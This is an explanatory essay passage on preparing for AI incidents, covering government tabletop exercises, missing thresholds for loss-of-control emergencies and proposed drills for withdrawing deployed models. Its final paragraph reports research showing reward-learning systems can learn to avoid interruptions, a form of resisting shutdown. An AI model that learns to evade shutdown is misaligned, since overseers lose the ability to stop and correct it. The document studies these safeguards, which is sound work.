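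Governments and researchers have mostly practised discussing AI incidents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has held two exercises with companies and foreign partners. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes their purpose as improving cooperation and information sharing during AI security incidents. In European exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, criminals used a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The organisers then introduced an equally capable open-weight rival, which removed officials' leverage over FlowGPT.

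Participants in the European exercises spent much of their time considering when the attacks would become a national crisis and how embarrassing it would be to act against a company the state had funded. This is useful practice, because deciding to stop a system can take longer than stopping it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that there are still no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

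There is little published evidence of developers practising the withdrawal of a model that customers are using. Planned retirements give engineers some practice at switching models off, but everyone knows the date months ahead. California may push developers to do more, since Newsom ordered officials in September to check regularly that a kill switch for frontier models works.

A realistic drill could be small. Someone outside the engineering team picks an hour, and the staff on duty have to withdraw one model in one region for ten minutes. Observers record when each person responded, which routes to the model still worked, whether customers' fallbacks took over, and how long the restart took. Customers with critical systems would need to agree in advance to take part, and the first few drills would probably annoy some of them.

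Drills during training need more care. Perez cites work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed in 2016 that a system that learns from rewards can also learn to avoid or seek out interruptions when they are repeated. Only some learning methods are free of this problem. The weights of a model in use don't normally change during a drill, but its developer may later train a new model on records of the old one's behavior. It would be sensible to leave the drills out of those records.
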